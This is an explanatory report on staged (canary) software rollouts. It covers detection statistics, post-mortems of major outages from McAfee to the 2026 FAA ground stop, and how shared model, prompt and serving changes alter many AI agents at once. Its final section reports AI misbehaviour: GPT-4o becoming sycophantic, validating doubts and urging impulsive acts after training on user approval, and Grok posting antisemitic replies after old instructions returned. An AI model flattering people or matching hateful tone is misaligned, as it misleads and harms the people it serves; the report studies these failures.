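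In more than 1,200 regional rollouts of Azure's management services, Gandalf raised 39 alarms, of which 37 were correct, and missed two real faults. Li and colleagues put its recall at 99.8 percent, which appears to be the share of all rollouts in which Gandalf missed nothing. Recall normally means the share of real faults that a system catches. Gandalf caught 37 of the 39 real faults, or about 95 percent. Both results are good, but the lower one is the better guide to how Gandalf performs when an update is faulty.

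An automatic decision to stop an update works only if people accept it. Gandalf once stopped an update in the canary regions, but the team responsible for the update insisted that the errors had nothing to do with its work, and the release manager overrode the decision. When Gandalf stopped the same update again in the pilot regions, the team investigated and found that its update was at fault.

A canary also delays good updates, and the delay does the most harm when the version still in use is itself causing harm. Sadeghian and colleagues compared ways of updating a model on 13 streams of data, eight real and five made by adding changes or faults to real data. When retraining a model was counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing the canary improved the overall result on 11 of the 13 streams. In their standard set-up, the canary lengthened each update by about 3,700 predictions,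 and for part of that time the outdated model still handled four predictions in five.

### Tests, experiments and switches that resemble a canary

Tests before release run chosen or recorded inputs on systems that customers do not depend on. Artificial requests can exercise most of the code, but Google notes that they rarely recreate the conditions that build up in a system in real use. They can also be dangerous, since a test on a billing system might charge real credit cards. Alternatively, the company can copy real requests to the new version and discard its answers. A canary goes further because real users depend on what it does.

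Like an A/B test, a canary gives two groups of users different versions, and Google describes canarying as a form of A/B testing. A shop usually runs an A/B test to get a reliable estimate of whether a new page sells more and by how much, whereas engineers usually run a canary to check whether a new version does harm. They stop the canary at the first convincing sign of harm, and are satisfied if the two groups look the same.

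In a blue-green deployment, a company keeps two complete copies of its system. One serves users while engineers install the new version on the other, and then the engineers redirect users to the new version. Going back is quick because the old copy is still running. But if all users move at once, the company can compare the new version only with how the old one performed earlier. Moving users over a few at a time makes this a canary release, though the company still has to run two full systems.

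A feature flag is a setting that turns part of a program on or off. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, a company can install new code everywhere with the flag off, turn the flag on for 1 percent of users, and turn it off again without a rollback. The company still has to choose the group, compare its results with those of other users, and wait before expanding. Turning a flag on for everyone is a fleet-wide configuration update, even if the code arrived in stages months earlier.

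### How many runs does it take to see a fault?

Call each use of the new version a run. Suppose a fault strikes a fraction p of runs, and that the runs are independent. A single run escapes the fault with probability 1 − p, and n runs all escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one case is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95 percent chance, (1 − p)ⁿ must equal 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is about 3/p.

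| How often the fault strikes | Canary runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it | Cases if a million machines each run the new version once |
|---|---|---|
| Every run | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 run in 10 | 29 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,000,000 | 1 |

The CrowdStrike file, which skipped these stages, belongs near the top of the table. Small canaries are very good at finding faults of that kind, which would also do the most damage across a fleet.

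By the same rule, if n runs pass without a case, a company can be 95 percent confident that the fault occurs in fewer than 3 in n runs. After 10,000 clean runs, the fault could still affect up to about 300 machines in a million. Each clean ring lowers that limit, to about 30 in a million after 100,000 clean runs.

The formula assumes that engineers will recognise a single case. That is reasonable for a new kind of crash, but many faults only make an existing problem more common. If a fraction a of runs fail under the old version and a fraction b under the new one, each group needs roughly

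n ≈ 10.8 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (b − a)²

runs for a 95 percent chance of noticing the difference, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the failure rate doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, that comes to about 32,000 runs in each group. A completely new fault that strikes 1 run in 1,000 needs only about 3,000.

Runs on the same machine are often not independent. Suppose a fault occurs on every run, but only on the one machine in 1,000 that has a certain component. A canary of 100 machines that each complete 1,000 runs produces 100,000 runs, but the chance that it includes even one vulnerable machine is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or less than 10 percent. More runs on the same machines would not raise that chance, so detecting the fault reliably requires more machines.

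A larger canary also doesn't help with a fault that needs time to develop. A program that slowly fills a computer's memory and crashes it after seven days will pass a one-day bake whether it runs on ten machines or a million. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), which gives advice on changing the instructions of AI applications, recommends sending 5 to 10 percent of traffic to the new instructions and watching for 24 to 48 hours. That test would also miss a fault that takes a week to show.

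If the delay varies from machine to machine, a larger canary helps a little. Suppose the fault is equally likely to appear at any moment, with an average delay of seven days. About 13 percent of the affected machines will show it on the first day, so a one-day canary needs about seven and a half times as many runs as the table lists.

The canary also keeps running the update while later rings receive it. With five rings and a day between them, the last ring receives the update four days after the canary. A fault that takes seven days to develop will appear in the canary three days after the whole fleet has the update. If the rollout took ten days, the canary would fail early enough to protect the last ring, if somebody was still monitoring the canary.

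### Five assumptions behind a canary

A clean result from a canary is good evidence about the rest of the fleet only if five things are true.

1. The canary resembles the fleet. Most of the faults that Gandalf caught came from mismatches, either with hardware or software that the tests had not included or with other components that relied on the updated one. One update passed every early stage and failed in a late production region in France, where it exposed a compatibility bug in another component. Li and colleagues report that only three customer subscriptions were affected, because the region was one step in a longer rollout.

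2. The fault moves something that engineers measure. Gandalf missed one of its two faults because the logs were incomplete. It missed the other because the faulty component reported a general timeout, which has many possible causes, instead of a specific error.

3. The fault shows within the bake time. One Azure network update made machines crash between 24 and 72 hours after they received it, because the new driver conflicted with old firmware on one hardware revision. Gandalf connected the crashes to the update, which was still in the canary regions. In another case, a faulty update deleted an important folder and nothing failed until a customer's own update needed it. Gandalf then attributed the failure to the customer's update.

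4. The company can undo the change. Reinstalling an old program is usually easy, but Microsoft warns that changes to databases and other stored data are harder to reverse. An agent may also have sent emails or made payments that remain after it returns to its old version. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* therefore recommends recording any compensating actions, the steps that staff take to put such effects right.

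5. One unit's result does not depend on which version the others run. The canary and the control often share databases and networks, so a bad canary can slow down both groups and leave no difference between them. Google gives a subtler example, in which the canary answers a user's first request and that answer changes the user's second request, which goes to the control. Statisticians call this interference, and it is a particular concern with AI agents that deal with one another. Google recommends also checking each group against fixed limits, such as a maximum failure rate. These can reveal that both groups have got worse, but not whether the new version is the cause.

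## Which other outages were not caught, and why?

CrowdStrike sent its detection rules to every customer at once, so the July 2024 outage doesn't show how well staged rollouts work. Other large outages are better evidence, because most of the operators already released at least some of their changes in stages. Some harmful changes went through a faster channel that had no stages. Others passed every stage and failed only when something triggered them weeks or months later. Microsoft checked each stage of an Azure Front Door change but moved on before the crashes began. In the US air traffic control network, one new router disrupted equipment that nobody had changed.

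Operators write most of the detailed accounts of such outages. They have the logs and know their systems, but they also have an interest in making a failure look like bad luck.

### Changes that went through a channel without stages

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers a new file of signatures, the patterns its software used to recognise malicious programs. One signature matched svchost.exe, a legitimate part of Windows, on computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3. McAfee had not tested the file on that combination of Windows and antivirus versions. The antivirus software removed svchost.exe, and the computers lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. McAfee released a corrected file the same day, but computers without a network connection could not download it, so technicians had to repair many by hand. George Kurtz, McAfee's chief technology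 officer at the time, later co-founded CrowdStrike.

Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors, had two outages of this kind in late 2025. If its network fails, visitors see error pages even though the websites' own servers are working. Cloudflare (2025) called the outage of 18 November its worst since 2019, because most of the core traffic on its network stopped. It happened in four steps:

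1. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or an automated program (a bot). The model works from a list of traits, called features. Every five minutes Cloudflare generates a new feature file and sends it to its whole network, so that it can respond quickly when bots change their tactics.
2. To build the list, Cloudflare's software asks a database for the columns of a certain table. At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the database's permissions, which made a second, underlying set of tables visible. The query did not specify which set it wanted, so it now returned duplicates.
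3. The software on Cloudflare's machines had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file contained more than 200.
4. The software had no way to handle the error and stopped, and visitors received error pages.

Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but a list of about 60 features would have to more than triple to exceed 200.

Engineers applied the new permissions to the database cluster one part at a time, but each file the query produced went to the entire network. Every five minutes, all the machines received either a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the cluster answered the query. The network failed, recovered and failed again until the whole cluster had the new permissions. Because all the machines received the same file, the gradual database change did not limit how many customers could be harmed, and no group of machines kept the good file for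 comparison.

The fluctuation also misled the engineers, who suspected an attack because internal faults rarely come and go. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to fail at the same time. An automatic test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after visitors to customers' sites first saw errors, but engineers did not stop producing new feature files until 14:24. They then sent out an older file and restarted the software. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and the remaining services recovered by 17:06. The main disruption therefore lasted about three hours, although *Code Orange* (2025), the plan Cloudflare published a month later, gives about two hours and ten minutes.

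Some customers were still on an older version of Cloudflare's software, which gave every visitor a bot score of zero, and websites that blocked suspected bots turned away real people. The older version did not return error pages, so a monitor that counted only error pages would have missed this.

Cloudflare was still working on better safeguards when its network failed again on 5 December. That week researchers had disclosed a serious vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites, and Cloudflare wanted its firewall to inspect larger requests. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers released this change gradually and noticed during the rollout that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Customers did not depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off through a global configuration system that sends changes to every server within seconds.

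Cloudflare used a kill switch, a mechanism for quickly disabling a firewall rule that is causing trouble. It had used the kill switch several times before, but never on a rule that runs another set of rules. The kill switch correctly skipped the rule, but later code still tried to use the rule's result and failed because there was none. This bug had been in the code for years.

The failure affected websites that used both Cloudflare's older software and its standard set of firewall rules. These sites accounted for about 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. The change went out at 08:47 UTC and had reached the whole network by 08:48. Automatic alerts followed at 08:50, and engineers had reversed the change everywhere by 09:12. The reversal took about a minute to spread because it used the same fast channel as the original change.

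The gradual release of the firewall change worked as intended and exposed a problem before customers noticed anything. The engineers responded by switching off an internal tool, which caused the harm. That change looked safe, and people tend to send changes that look safe through the fast channel. To protect against this error of judgement, a rule must require every change to go through stages, not only those considered risky.

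In *Code Orange*, published on 19 December 2025, Cloudflare committed to releasing configuration changes in stages and reversing them automatically if something looked wrong, as it already did with software. It planned to have this in place by the end of March 2026. New software already went first to Cloudflare's own employees' traffic and then to growing percentages of customers, starting with those on the free plan. Configuration changes went through a system called Quicksilver, which reaches 90 percent of its servers within seconds. Under the plan, each team would have to decide beforehand which measures indicate a failure and how to respond.

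The plan also covered what software should do when it receives a bad file. Cloudflare acknowledged that its software should have fallen back on safe default values in November and let traffic through. Bot detection would have got worse for a while, but websites would have stayed online. This protection works even if nobody detects the fault during a rollout. For a security product, however, letting traffic through unchecked also lets attackers through, and Cloudflare expected to give some customers the choice.

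### Faults that reached the whole fleet before anything triggered them

A staged rollout tests new code only under the conditions that occur during the rollout. CrowdStrike's sensor code passed its staged release in February 2024 because no rule yet used the 21st field. Fastly, Google and Microsoft have each had an outage with a similar history.

Fastly, like Cloudflare, delivers websites to visitors through a worldwide network. According to *Summary of June 8 outage* by Rockwell, the company's head of strategy and operations, Fastly began deploying software with an undiscovered bug on 12 May 2021. On 8 June, one customer changed a setting. The change was valid, but it met the conditions that triggered the bug, and 85 percent of Fastly's network began to return errors.

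Fastly's monitoring detected the outage within a minute, at 09:48 UTC. Engineers found the setting responsible at 10:27 and disabled it, and 95 percent of the network was working normally within 49 minutes of the start. Because a single setting triggered the fault, they could restore service before repairing the code. They began deploying a fix for the bug itself at 17:25.

The timing was partly luck. If the customer had made the same change while only a few of Fastly's machines had the new software, only those machines would have failed, and the contrast with the others would have been clear. Suppose such a trigger occurs at random, once every 27 days on average, the gap between 12 May and 8 June. The chance of one occurring during a week-long rollout is then 1 − e^(−7/27), or about 23 percent. A single gap is a poor basis for an average, but the calculation illustrates why a rare trigger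 will usually occur after the rollout has ended.

One customer's valid setting could also take down service for Fastly's other customers, and no rollout would have removed that weakness. Rockwell accepted that the company should have anticipated the outage and promised to make more use of technology that isolates customers' programs from one another.

The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025 is the clearest example of a staged rollout that could not have found the fault. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), on the status page of Ventrata, a business that relies on Google's services, reproduces Google's incident report in full. The fault was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May Google added a feature for extra quota checks and released the code region by region. The new code would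 run only when a certain kind of policy arrived. None did during the rollout, so the rollout showed only that the program worked while the new code was idle.

At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, somebody added a policy with blank fields. Google applies quotas worldwide, so its databases copied the policy to every region within seconds. The new code tried to use a missing value and had no instructions for that case, so Service Control crashed and restarted repeatedly in all regions. Requests to many Google products failed, though Google did not publish what share.

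Google had a switch, which it calls a red button, to turn off the new checks. Its engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the checks everywhere within 40. But in the largest regions, the many copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the database they all needed. Google had to restart them more slowly, and us-central1 took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google's first summary, quoted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), another customer's status page, gives three hours for the whole incident and about two for the recovery of the other regions. The outage also disabled the system on which Google posts its incident reports, so the first notice appeared about an hour late. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

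Google claims in its report that a feature flag would have let its staff catch the problem in staging. With a flag, Google could have turned on the new checks for its internal projects first and then for one region after another. This would have helped if the faulty policy had arrived while the flag was on for only a few projects. But if Google had finished turning on the flag before 12 June without encountering such a policy, the outage would still have happened. Google's promise to copy policy data to its regions gradually, with time to check for problems, deals more directly with what happened that day. The slower copying means that different regions will briefly apply different quotas.

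Exchange Online, the email service in Microsoft 365, failed on 12 November 2026, more than three months after the fault had entered its servers. An early report, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026), attributed the outage to two bugs, one of which had gone undetected for three months. US officials linked this outage and several others that week to hurried patching. Microsoft (2026), in its final report of 20 November, instead describes a single defect that three operating conditions exposed.

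The defect came from Microsoft's fix for its gateway servers, the machines that receive connections from users and pass them on. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who explained the failure publicly, as saying that the fix went through Microsoft's staged process from July, reached the whole world over several weeks, and ran for more than three months without causing problems. Under heavy load, the defect caused lock contention, in which many tasks wait to use the same resource. A server with more processor cores runs more tasks at once, so the queue gets longer. Microsoft had mostly run its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores, where the effect was milder.

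On 12 November three conditions came together:

- At 01:07 UTC, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, onto the gateways that handled Exchange Online. This is a normal way to work around a problem elsewhere.
- About 14 percent of the gateways' capacity was out of service.
- North America reached its daily peak.

Microsoft considers this combination normal and says that the servers could have handled it without the defect. The failure then spread from server to server because Microsoft's systems sent the traffic of each unresponsive server to those still working. With 14 percent of capacity missing, each remaining server already had to carry about 16 percent more traffic than normal (1/0.86 ≈ 1.16). With half the servers missing, each remaining server has to carry twice the normal load, and with 80 percent missing, five times.

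More than 80 percent of the gateway servers stopped responding in less than two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), which follows the final report, applies that figure to servers in North America. The gateways are divided into partitions so that trouble in one does not spread, but a separate fault stopped that safeguard from working. Microsoft at first mistook the problem for a surge in traffic. It established that the problem was the number of missing servers only at 19:20 UTC, three hours after users began to lose access.

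Microsoft's usual rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change that was several months old, so engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier behaviour. They then took each server out of service, restarted it, installed the update, restarted it again and returned it to use. Servers returned to use too early failed again under the waiting traffic. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a summary of the final report, dates the disruption from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, almost 24 hours.

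Deutscher writes that the outage cut off 450 million users from their inboxes. That figure is better read as an upper limit, because 365Fanatic notes that the severity varied by region and some people had partial or intermittent access. Microsoft extended how long its servers retried undelivered messages from 24 to 48 hours, and found no business messages permanently lost. IBTimes UK also reports errors in the connectors that link OpenAI's and Anthropic's assistants to Microsoft 365, so programs built on different companies' models lost the same tool at the same time.

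A longer bake time would hardly have helped. The update had already run on Microsoft's own fleet, including the newer machines, for over three months, and few companies could hold every change back for that long. A load test on the newest hardware, with the heaviest traffic that Microsoft considered normal, would have been much more likely to catch the problem, because engineers can create rare conditions in a load test instead of waiting for them to occur during a canary.

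### Crashes that began after the health check

Azure Front Door receives requests at sites around the world and passes them to the right servers for Microsoft and other companies. On 29 October 2025 it failed for more than eight hours. Microsoft traced the failure to valid changes that customers had made to their settings. Two different versions of Microsoft's management software had processed these changes, and the combination produced data that the servers could not handle.

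Front Door released this kind of data in stages and checked the servers' health after each one, but it waited only about a minute between stages. A server that received the faulty data crashed about five minutes later, because it processed part of the data in the background. The data entered the system at 15:35 UTC and had reached most of the network by 15:39. Every check passed, because the first servers did not crash until 15:41.

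This also made the rollback harder. Front Door keeps a copy of the latest configuration that passed its checks, called the last known good configuration, to return to if a later change fails. The faulty data had passed, so the system saved it in that copy. Engineers had to repair the copy before using it, then bring the servers back gradually so that returning traffic did not overload them. Microsoft considered the service restored at 00:05 UTC on 30 October.

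In this case a slightly longer wait would have been enough, because the crashes would have appeared in Microsoft's own test environment six minutes after the first stage. Waiting six minutes at each of the five stages would mean that a customer's change took half an hour to arrive everywhere. That delay matters if the customer wants to block an attack, but it is small compared with eight hours of failure.

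### One new router and a shared network

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, is replacing the copper lines in its communications network with optical fibre. Its contractor, L3Harris, installs new routers that let older equipment exchange data with newer digital systems. The project is expected to convert more than 3,600 routers. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that L3Harris had told lawmakers it had installed 400 and that only 69 were in operation.

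On 13 November 2026 an L3Harris technician installed one of them in El Dorado, Arkansas. Soon after it was switched on, it sent out thousands of connection attempts and overwhelmed older routers elsewhere in the network. Radar and communications signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct aircraft at high altitude. The FAA ordered a nationwide ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off. The Associated Press, in a report carried by WSVN, called it the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Deutscher puts the number of cancelled flights at more than 12,000.

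The FAA and L3Harris explained the failure differently. In December, FAA head Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee that an improper configuration and a bad installation were to blame. He said the technician first tried to install the router on 21 October and gave up. When the technician returned on 13 November, the fibre line had a fault he didn't know about, and the router could not configure itself properly. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through", and a flood of signals spread from a backup copper line across the network. He also promised closer supervision of the contractor, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*.

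In a statement shortly before the hearing, L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre. It said it had asked the manufacturer to modify the software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which makes the new routers, replied that it had received no such request. The company had said earlier that it believed the device worked as the installer had configured it.

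These accounts mostly fit together. A faulty line and a forced installation could explain why this router misbehaved that day, and an incompatibility could explain why the older routers couldn't handle it. If the installation was the whole cause, more careful technicians would prevent a repeat during the rest of the project, but if the routers are incompatible, any site with both types could be at risk. Bedford spoke of "a dormant vulnerability" in the network's design, and the FAA disabled a suspect function on about 60 routers as a precaution. The FAA's findings were still preliminary when he testified.

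The FAA was in effect in the early part of a staged rollout, with about 2 percent of the new routers in use. Going slowly normally limits the harm from a bad unit to that unit and its users, but it did not do so here because every router was connected to the same network. Comparing new routers with old ones would not have revealed the cause, since the old ones became overloaded. An operator can protect against this kind of failure by limiting how much traffic one device may send to the others.

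The earlier installations were less reassuring than they seemed. Officials said that L3Harris had installed the same devices at least 68 times without trouble. By the rule for clean runs, the failure rate could still have been as high as about 4 percent, or roughly 150 failures in 3,600 installations. A router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier had also malfunctioned, so the record was not quite clean. L3Harris pointed to similar upgrades at thousands of sites over the years, but upgrades with different equipment are weak evidence about this router.

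### Comparing the outages

In all these cases, the operators' monitoring or their customers noticed the main failure quickly, so the table below does not include the assumption that a fault must change something engineers measure. That assumption may still fail often without appearing here, because companies publish detailed accounts of failures that many customers noticed, but seldom of changes that made a service slightly worse for months. These accounts also leave out faulty changes that a canary stopped, so a list of outages can show how staged rollouts fail but not how often.

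Recovery time depended heavily on whether engineers could undo the trigger remotely. Fastly disabled one setting and Cloudflare reversed one change in December, and both recovered most of their service in under an hour. In the longest outages, the machines could not download a repair, the saved copy was faulty, or the change was too old for the usual tools.

| Outage | Trigger | Was the change staged? | Canary assumption that failed | Time to recovery |
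|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, 21 April 2010 | Signature that matched part of Windows | No | No canary | Corrected file the same day, with many machines repaired by hand |
| Fastly, 8 June 2021 | A customer's valid setting, which exposed a bug deployed from 12 May | Setting: no. Code: stages not described | The fault shows within the bake time | 49 minutes for 95 percent of the network |
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | Detection rule that used the 21st field | Rule: no. Sensor code: yes | For the code, the fault shows within the bake time | File withdrawn after 78 minutes, about 99 percent of sensors online after ten days |
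| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | Policy with blank fields | Policy: no. Code: yes, by region | The fault shows within the bake time | About 2 hours in most regions, 3 hours in all |
| Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025 | Incompatible data produced from customers' settings | Yes, with about a minute between stages | The fault shows within the bake time, and the company can undo the change | More than 8 hours |
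| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | Feature file above the size limit | File: no. Database change: yes | No canary for the file | About 3 hours for most traffic, 5 hours 40 minutes for all services |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Switching off an internal testing tool | No | No canary | 25 minutes |
| Exchange Online, 12 November 2026 | Heavy load on gateways with a defect from July | Yes, over several weeks | The fault shows within the bake time, and the company can undo the change | Almost 24 hours |
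| FAA network, 13 November 2026 | Forced installation of one router | Yes, site by site | The canary resembles the fleet, and one unit's result does not depend on the others | Several hours |

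## How do AI agents come to change all at once, and has it happened?

The operators in the last section soon learned that something had failed, because websites went down or radar signals dropped out, but a bad change to an AI agent can leave it running while it does its work worse. Since 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which created the Grok chatbot, have all published accounts of changes that did this to their own products. These products include chatbots and agents, and both depend on models and instructions that one company can change for everyone.

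### Five channels, and what version pinning can fix

An agent's operator, the business or person that runs it, sets the name of the model the agent should use. That name can be a model alias, which the provider can point to a newer version without any action by the operator. For example, if a provider sells a model called Atlas, an agent set to use "Atlas" gets the March version in March and the June version in June. With version pinning, the operator instead names a specific version, such as "Atlas, March version", and the agent stays on it until the operator changes the setting.

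Pinning deals with only one of the five ways in which a single decision can change many agents.

| What changes | Who controls it | Does the operator hear about it? | What pinning the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model behind an alias | The model's provider | Not always | Prevents the change until the operator chooses it |
| The system prompt | The maker of the product, or the operator for an agent it built itself | Often not, if the agent is a finished product | Nothing |
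| Serving software and safety filters | The provider, or the cloud company that hosts the model | Seldom, because most of these changes are routine | Nothing |
| The agent software | The maker of the product | Sometimes, through release notes or a notice on the screen | Nothing, though the operator may be able to stay on an older version of the software |
| Retirement of a model | The provider | Normally, since agents that still ask for the old model would fail | Postpones the change until the retirement date |

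When a provider moves an alias, the agent gets new weights, the numbers learned in training that determine a model's answers. This is a particular problem for banks, which must test a model before relying on it. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) point out in *Recursive Governance* that a provider can replace the weights on its own schedule, so a bank's approval may be out of date a day after the bank gives it. They propose software that records each agent's model version and a fingerprint of its system prompt, and regularly asks the provider's servers whether the version has changed. If the provider reports the version truthfully, this would reveal a new model behind an alias, but not a fault in the serving software, which changes neither the version nor the prompt. To catch changes in behaviour, they would also compare an agent's reasoning with a baseline of recorded runs, with at least 500 runs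 for the riskiest agents. So far they have tried this only in a simulation of 17 agents.

The system prompt is the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. A company can edit one line of it, and the new wording applies from the next request or session. An operator that writes its own prompt controls these changes. Someone who uses a finished product, such as ChatGPT or Grok, gets whatever prompt the company has written.

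Serving software runs the model on the provider's chips, sends each request to a suitable server, and picks each next word from the probabilities the model calculates. Safety filters are separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them. If a provider tightens a filter, an agent that tests its owner's network for weaknesses might start to receive refusals, even though the model and its version have not changed.

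Agent software, the program around the model, contains default settings and rules about how much of a long conversation to keep. Operators can sometimes delay updates to this software, as CrowdStrike's customers could with sensor code, but a setting that the agent's developer sends from its own servers may arrive anyway.

Operators can pin a model version only until the provider retires it. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, note that cloud providers retire models on timelines that developers don't control. All operators who pinned a retiring version face the same deadline, but they can test the successor and switch before then, so their agents will change over weeks rather than in one hour. Until they switch, they go without any improvements in the newer version. If a provider withdraws a model suddenly, for instance because it is dangerous, operators lose that testing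 time.

### GPT-4o becomes flattering

In late April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic, or overly agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that confirmed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had given all users the same default personality, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

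The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One of them used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT as a training signal. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened another signal that had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI had run three kinds of check that bear on this fault:

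- Offline tests, which put prepared questions to the model, generally looked good. They covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests that could stop a release measured sycophancy.
- An A/B test gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to the model. Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly raised sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time.

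An OpenAI update had good numbers, but staff had unfavorable impressions of it. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was the step most like a canary release. Its measures improved despite the fault in the update, because flattery pleases people in the short term and OpenAI was measuring whether people were pleased. A larger test would only have made the company more confident in the update. To detect the fault, someone had to decide beforehand that agreeing too readily was a form of harm, and then measure it.

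The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery without changing the model. On Monday it began returning all users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. Some people therefore had the flattering model for about five days. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

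OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a release even if the A/B results are good, and to announce even subtle updates. It also planned to let users volunteer to test some updates early. These volunteers can describe problems that nobody thought to measure.

### Three faults in Anthropic's serving software

In August and September 2025 some users of Anthropic's Claude models received worse answers, although Anthropic had not changed the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three separate faults:

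1. From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts, and the answers were worse. At first this affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers sent more requests to the wrong ones, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share was 16 percent. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, and it had reached every platform by 18 September.
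2. On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers, which then occasionally picked very unlikely words. An answer to an English question might contain Thai characters, and computer code might contain obvious errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.
3. Also in late August, Anthropic rewrote the code that chooses each next word. The rewrite removed a temporary repair from December 2024 that had been hiding a latent fault in the compiler, the tool that translates programs into instructions for the chips. The most likely word sometimes disappeared from consideration. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5, reversed the change for that model on 4 September, and reversed it for Opus 3 on 12 September after further reports from users.

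Pinning a model version would not have helped, because the same version was giving worse answers. The choice of host mattered much more. Customers can also rent Claude through Amazon and Google. At most 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service went to the wrong servers, and on Google's the share was below 0.0004 percent. The word-selection faults did not affect either service, but the routing fix reached Amazon's last.

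The routing fault affected a small share of requests but a much larger share of people. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. An agent makes many requests to complete one task. If each request had an independent 0.8 percent chance of going to the wrong server, a task with 50 requests would have a 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or 33 percent, chance of including at least one such error. The actual errors were not independent, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to follow it. As a result, some people had much worse service than others.

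Anthropic tested changes on benchmarks, had engineers try them, and deployed them to small canary groups first. Its tests still missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and completes the task. The company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, making the problem harder to reproduce. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and the complaints did not point to one cause.

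An average can easily hide such a fault. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 10 percent of answers are normally poor, but 20 percent are poor on the wrong servers. If 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall share of poor answers rises from 10 to 10.08 percent. By the earlier formula for comparing two groups, engineers would need about 3 million graded answers in each group to detect that rise reliably. If they compared answers from the two kinds of server instead, they would need only about 270 from each. But they would first have to suspect the routing, and Anthropic admits that it did not immediately connect a rise in complaints on 29 August with that day's routine change.

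The public explanation also came late. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a status-page record, shows that the company was still adding Opus 3 to the list of affected models on 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault. Early complaints had been hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback, and the company opened an investigation only when they became more frequent in late August.

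Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that customers use. Continuous tests would detect a fault like the routing error, which began with a server change rather than a new model release.

### Old instructions return to Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to people on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, an update to the software that supplies Grok's instructions restored some old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. Grok began to post antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, sometimes without prompting. Staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account that the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot.

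xAI experimented with Grok's instructions and traced the cause to three lines. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. None of these was an instruction to post extremist content, but when a thread already contained hateful posts, Grok matched their tone. A reviewer could easily have approved the lines beforehand.

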